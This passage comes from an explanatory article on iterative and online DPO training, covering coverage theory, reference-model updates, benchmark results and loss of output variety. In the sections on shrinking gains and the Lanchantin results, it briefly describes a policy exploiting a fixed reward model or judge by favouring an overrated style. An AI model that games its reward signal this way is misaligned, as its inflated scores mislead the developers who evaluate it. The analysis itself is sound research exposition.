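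2. A reward model, judge or person labels them, and the developer forms a pair, often from the best and worst.
3. The developer trains the policy on the new pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
4. The updated policy becomes the generator for the next round.

Iterative DPO usually samples new responses in a few large rounds, while online DPO samples them for every training step. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies these methods by the number of training steps between updates to the model that generates responses. Online DPO updates that model after every step, and offline DPO never does. The paper uses the term "semi-online" for anything in between.

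New samples help most with responses that are rare but not absent. Suppose the starting model gives a certain kind of response 1% of the time, labellers prefer it, and each round triples its odds:

| Round | Share of samples of this kind | Pairs that contrast it with another kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 15.3% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 33.7% |
| 5 | 45.0% | 49.5% |
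| 6 | 71.1% | 41.1% |
| 7 | 88.0% | 21.1% |

If every pair came from the starting model, the share of useful contrasts would stay at 2%. The tripling is invented, but real training can produce the same pattern, including the drop in that share over the last two rounds, when most samples are already the preferred kind.

Developers also have to decide which reference model to use in later rounds. They can keep the original one, or replace it with the latest policy, as in the procedure that *Humanline* (2025) describes, which loads both models from the last checkpoint. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, point out that replacing it applies the reward again in every round. After K rounds, the ideal policy is proportional to

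ref(y | x) × exp( K × r(x, y) / beta )

Training for K rounds, with the latest model as the reference in each round, has the same effect as dividing beta by K. In the earlier example with two answers, B started at 10% and had a reward 1 higher than the other answer, so a beta of 1 gave it a probability of 23%. That target stays at 23% in every round if the original reference model is kept, but if the reference is updated each round, B reaches 45% after two rounds, 69% after three and 94% after five.

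Kim and colleagues saw a slight decline with REBEL, a related method that fits differences in reward directly and replaces its reference model each round. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the repeated reward was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%. Chance could explain differences this small.

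### Why offline DPO needs broader coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, gave an early theoretical account of the difference between offline and online methods. They assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. Their stronger condition, global coverage, requires a constant C such that, for every policy π, every prompt x and every response y,

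π(y | x) / ref(y | x) ≤ C

The condition is strict because "every policy" includes one that always gives the same very unlikely response. If the reference model assigns some response a probability of 10⁻¹², C must be at least 10¹². The weaker condition, local coverage, requires the same inequality only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference model is below a chosen limit.

For both DPO and RLHF, Song and colleagues prove a bound of this form:

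shortfall in the RLHF objective ≤ constant × C × √(average squared error of the reward on the reference model's responses)

DPO needs the C from global coverage, while RLHF needs only the C from local coverage, which is never larger and can be much smaller. This is because RLHF samples from the policy during training to measure the KL penalty. If the reward model's scores are bounded, this penalty keeps the policy within a known distance of the reference model, a guarantee that DPO lacks.

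The counterexample has three possible responses, of which the reference model can write only two. If beta is 0.1 and DPO learns implicit rewards for those two that are each 0.001 too low, each gets about 1% less probability than it should, and the missing 1% goes to the third. The reference model gives that third response a probability of zero, so the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity, even though the reward is almost exactly right on everything in the data. With a real language model, the divergence would be finite but could be very large.

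In this theory, online training needs no new labels, because the reward model learns from the original pairs and the new samples serve only to control the policy. Song and colleagues turned this into a method called HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO and measures it on fresh, unlabelled samples. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5%, and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 30.7%. Some of the benefit of online training is therefore available without new labels.

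In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared methods on small artificial problems and on language models. They found that sampling from the policy helps most when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model. Each update then moves the policy closer to those responses, so the next samples are closer too. When the reference model already writes good responses often, offline training can be enough.

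Kim and colleagues extend the theory to iterative DPO with new labels. They use a related coverage constant C, which is large when the starting model rarely writes the responses needed to identify the target policy. Leaving out constants, the number of labelled pairs needed to bring the error in the policy's parameters down to ε is about

- C / ε² for offline DPO
- the larger of R² / ε² and C × log(R / ε) for on-policy DPO

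R limits how far the target can be from the starting policy. If C is 1,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, offline DPO needs about 100,000 pairs and on-policy DPO needs about 3,900. Poor coverage hinders offline DPO throughout training, but it hinders on-policy DPO mainly at the start, because coverage improves as the policy approaches the target. The proof assumes that the policy is much simpler than a neural network and that the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

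### Recent tests of fresh sampling

Kim and colleagues also compared the two approaches in practice by training Pythia-1.4B to summarise Reddit posts. One version used new pairs in each of five rounds, and the other made five passes over the first round's pairs. Those pairs also came from the model itself, so both versions began with on-policy data. Averaged over five runs, quality kept rising with new pairs, but with fixed pairs it levelled off early and fell after the first pass.

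This comparison changes the number of different responses as well as their source, because the on-policy version was trained on five sets of pairs and the offline version on one. A stricter control would draw new responses from the starting model in each round.

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they updated the generator while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair combined a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. For general instructions, a reward model picked the best and worst responses.

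| Training | Math500, competition problems | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Generator updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| Generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Generator updated every 5 steps | – | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Occasional updates worked about as well as updating after every step. Online DPO matched or exceeded GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, which reached 58.1% and 75.2% here. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be better than GPT-4 Turbo on 83% of instructions, so part of the AlpacaEval gain, unlike the mathematics scores, probably comes from a style that the reward model and the judge both favour.

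Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points in mathematics and by 30 on open-ended instructions. These results fit poorly with the hypothesis in *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) that on-policy data help mainly on tasks with right and wrong answers, although *SIMPLEMIX* reports support for it from its own experiments.

A model's own responses are not always the best place to start. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models for two rounds, using either the model's own responses or the UltraFeedback responses, which came from many models. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

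| Preference data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B after SFT | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback, one round | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own responses, one round | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback, two rounds | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback, then own responses | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama did best after two rounds of training on its own responses, reaching 44.5%. Zephyr did best when trained first on other models' responses and then on its own. Neither source helped Phi-2 much, the weakest model, and training on its own responses made it worse in the first round.

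Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing preference training into two stages. Early on, the model needs varied responses, and later it needs high-quality responses close to its own. This is compatible with Tajwar and colleagues' recommendation to use on-policy samples when good responses are unlikely, because a model can learn from good responses that appear in only a few per cent of its samples. If they almost never appear, it needs to get them from another source.

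### How gains change from round to round

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both generator and judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, an influential early example of repeated rounds. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B with supervised learning on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A separate, fixed model then wrote new prompts. For each prompt, the trained model wrote four responses and scored each one three times, and the responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair.

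The uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.9% after SFT, 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two. The second gain was almost as large as the first, but the second round also had more pairs (6,942 compared with 3,964). Win rates rose for most kinds of instruction but not for mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better, and they expect the gains to level off.

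Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, ran four rounds of a method called SynPO. In each round, a copy of the starting model learns to turn the policy's answers into ones more like GPT-4 Turbo's, using 18,000 examples. This "improver" then rewrites the policy's answers to 50,000 new prompts. The rewritten answers become the chosen responses, and the starting model's answers become the rejected ones. The table compares SynPO with two other methods, using length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an SFT version of Mistral-7B:

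| Round | SynPO | Self-rewarding | Best and worst of five own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 22.4% | 9.3% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 24.6% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 34.0% | 26.1% | 11.6% |

The last column is the closest to ordinary iterative DPO with a single base model, and it shows the smallest gains. The other two methods used GPT-4 Turbo's answers, SynPO through the improver and the self-rewarding version through its initial training data, so their advantage does not come from repeated sampling alone. One round of training on UltraFeedback's responses from many models gave 21.5%, well above the result of four rounds on the model's own responses. Sun and colleagues used the same Mistral model, which they call Zephyr, and found that it also learned more at first from other models.

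SynPO's gains shrank after the second round. In the fourth round, its score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, fell from 24.1% to 22.8% for Mistral and from 32.5% to 31.4% for Llama-3-8B. SynPO restarts from the initial model in each round and adds the new pairs to the old ones, so part of the improvement between rounds may come from training on more data.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment on general instructions, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 32.0% to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, with a smaller gain each round. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%.

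Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, found that improvement stopped earlier with SPIN, a method that uses a dataset's existing answer as the chosen response and the model's own as the rejected one. Zephyr-7B's average score over six tests was 58.7% before SPIN, 59.6% after the first round, 59.0% after the second and 58.6% after the third. From the second round on, the model's new responses had almost the same distribution of log-probabilities as the previous round's.

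The remedy uses GPT-4o-mini to decide which response in each pair is better, because GPT-4o-mini rated about 30% of the model's answers as at least equal to the dataset's. The method also adds trained noise to the reference model's scores for rejected responses. With both changes, Zephyr's average rose to 61.2%.

Yang and colleagues argue that SPIN stalls because the chosen responses are already much more or less probable than the rejected ones, which makes the loss small. This cannot be true at the start of a round, when every margin is zero. A simpler explanation is that SPIN's chosen responses never change, and the model had already trained on them during SFT. SPIN's stalling is therefore weak evidence about methods that replace both responses.

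### Why the gains shrink

One possible cause is that the chosen and rejected responses become too similar. As the policy improves, its worst samples improve too. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the model's internal representations of the two responses moved closer together over rounds of self-rewarding training. As these representations converge, the DPO update shrinks. The paper's proposed remedy is to take rejected responses from the original model and chosen ones from a temporary model trained one step ahead. SynPO also uses the original model's answers as rejected responses, which may help explain why its gains lasted for several rounds.

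If the labeller stays fixed, each round can move the policy toward responses that the reward model or judge overrates, and the next round then samples more of them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, which addresses this by training the judge along with the policy. But a judge that changes with the policy can share the policy's mistakes.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which the reward is the model's own log-probability for a response. Training then reinforces responses that are already probable. If beta is 1 and the reference model changes each round, every round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. A response that starts at 60% against a single alternative rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, even if the two are equally good. This can be useful when the most probable answer tends to be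 correct, but it can't correct the model when that answer is wrong.

The third cause is a loss of variety across all the model's samples. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people with a name, a birthplace and a job. It chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Offline DPO reduced variety, and online DPO reduced it further, probably because a less varied model produces less varied training data.

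The three causes would have different measurable effects. If the responses are converging, the gap between the labeller's scores for chosen and rejected responses shrinks. If the model is exploiting the labeller, those scores keep rising while results on an independent test get worse. If the model is losing variety, it gives fewer distinct answers to the same prompt, even when their average quality doesn't fall. Benchmark scores alone are not enough to distinguish these causes, so any of them could explain the small declines in later rounds of SynPO and REBEL.

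### Choosing pairs for variety

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) addresses the loss of variety by changing which samples form a pair, while keeping the ordinary DPO loss. A reward model scores the samples, and the method keeps those near the top and bottom of the range. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 20%, the chosen response comes from those scoring at least 8 and the rejected one from those scoring at most 2. DivPO picks the rarest of the high-scoring responses as chosen and the most common of the low-scoring ones as rejected. It can measure rarity by the model's own probability for a response, by how often its words occur in the other samples, or by asking a judge.

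When inventing people, models trained online with DivPO produced attributes that were up to 45.6% more varied than those from models trained with online DPO, with better quality according to a reward model. The attributes were also up to 30% more varied than the original model's. For a story-writing task, the researchers sampled 100 responses to each of 5,000 prompts, so the method can require a very large pool.

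Rare responses may also be short. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, applied DivPO to short stories and found that the chosen responses averaged 50 words fewer than the rejected ones, so training on these pairs would teach the model to write shorter stories.

Their alternative starts with a pair of stories for each request. The model first writes a story normally, then redrafts it under instructions to avoid its usual patterns, much as negatively-correlated sampling uses a different prompt to draw out unusual responses. The redraft becomes the chosen response if it meets four conditions:

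- Its quality score is at least the median for first drafts.
- Its quality score is higher than its own first draft's.
- It is more varied than its first draft, as measured by entropy.
- The two differ in length by at most five words.

Deshpande and colleagues kept the 3,000 pairs with the largest gain in variety from 200,000 such pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-2-7B, each on pairs it had generated. Both models' outputs became more varied on four creative tasks, with small gains or losses in quality. Training the larger Olmo-2-13B on pairs from Olmo-2-7B also made its outputs more varied.

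This shows that a model can learn to give answers by default that it previously gave only when asked to be different. It was a single round, so we cannot tell from it whether the method would prevent variety from shrinking over many rounds.

### The cost of repeated sampling

The 3,000 pairs in *Diverse, not Short* required 400,000 stories from each model, and scoring each pair for quality and variety took four more model calls. Training took only about two hours on one graphics processor. A lighter version replaced the scoring models with simple word statistics.

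In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, each prompt needs four responses and twelve judgements. Kim and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt in each of three rounds. With about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, that comes to 360,000 responses and as many scores, three times as many as a comparable fixed dataset needs. The extra sampling and scoring raised the win rate by about 4 points over offline DPO.

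Developers can avoid some of this extra work by sampling answers to different prompts in each round, rather than to every prompt each time. In *Humanline*'s version of online DPO, the total amount of data was about the same as in offline training. Human labelling is harder to repeat because training has to wait for it after every round. Most of these experiments therefore use a reward model or judge, which the model being trained is more likely to exploit.

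Online training also has to run generation alongside training. In their comparison of offline and online training, Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train the model and another 8 to generate responses. Updating the generator only every 10 or 100 steps lets it produce many responses in parallel, and their results suggest that this reduces performance only slightly.

### Responses that the model never writes

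Fresh sampling corrects the mismatch between the data and the current policy. It can also make rare responses common if labellers recognise them, but it does not help with responses that never appear. If the kind of response that started at 1% in the earlier table had started at one in a million, 10,000 pairs would have had about a 2% chance of including it. Training might still make it more likely by generalising from similar responses, but the developer could not count on that.

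When training on mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues could form a pair only if the model had solved a problem in some samples and failed in others. They skipped roughly half of the problems in each batch because the sampled answers were all right or all wrong. As the model improves over more rounds, it may solve a few of the hard problems, but the first correct solution still has to turn up by chance.

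Kim and colleagues' theory has the same limit. On-policy DPO reduces the number of pairs needed after learning has begun, but both methods need about C pairs to begin, and C can be extremely large when the starting model rarely writes useful responses. They also prove that a different design removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. It takes half the responses from the policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen to spread widely over the possible kinds of response. Their language-model experiments do not test this design, and constructing such a distribution for real text would be difficult. Sun and colleagues' result with Zephyr suggests a simpler version, in which the model trains first on other models' responses and then on its own.
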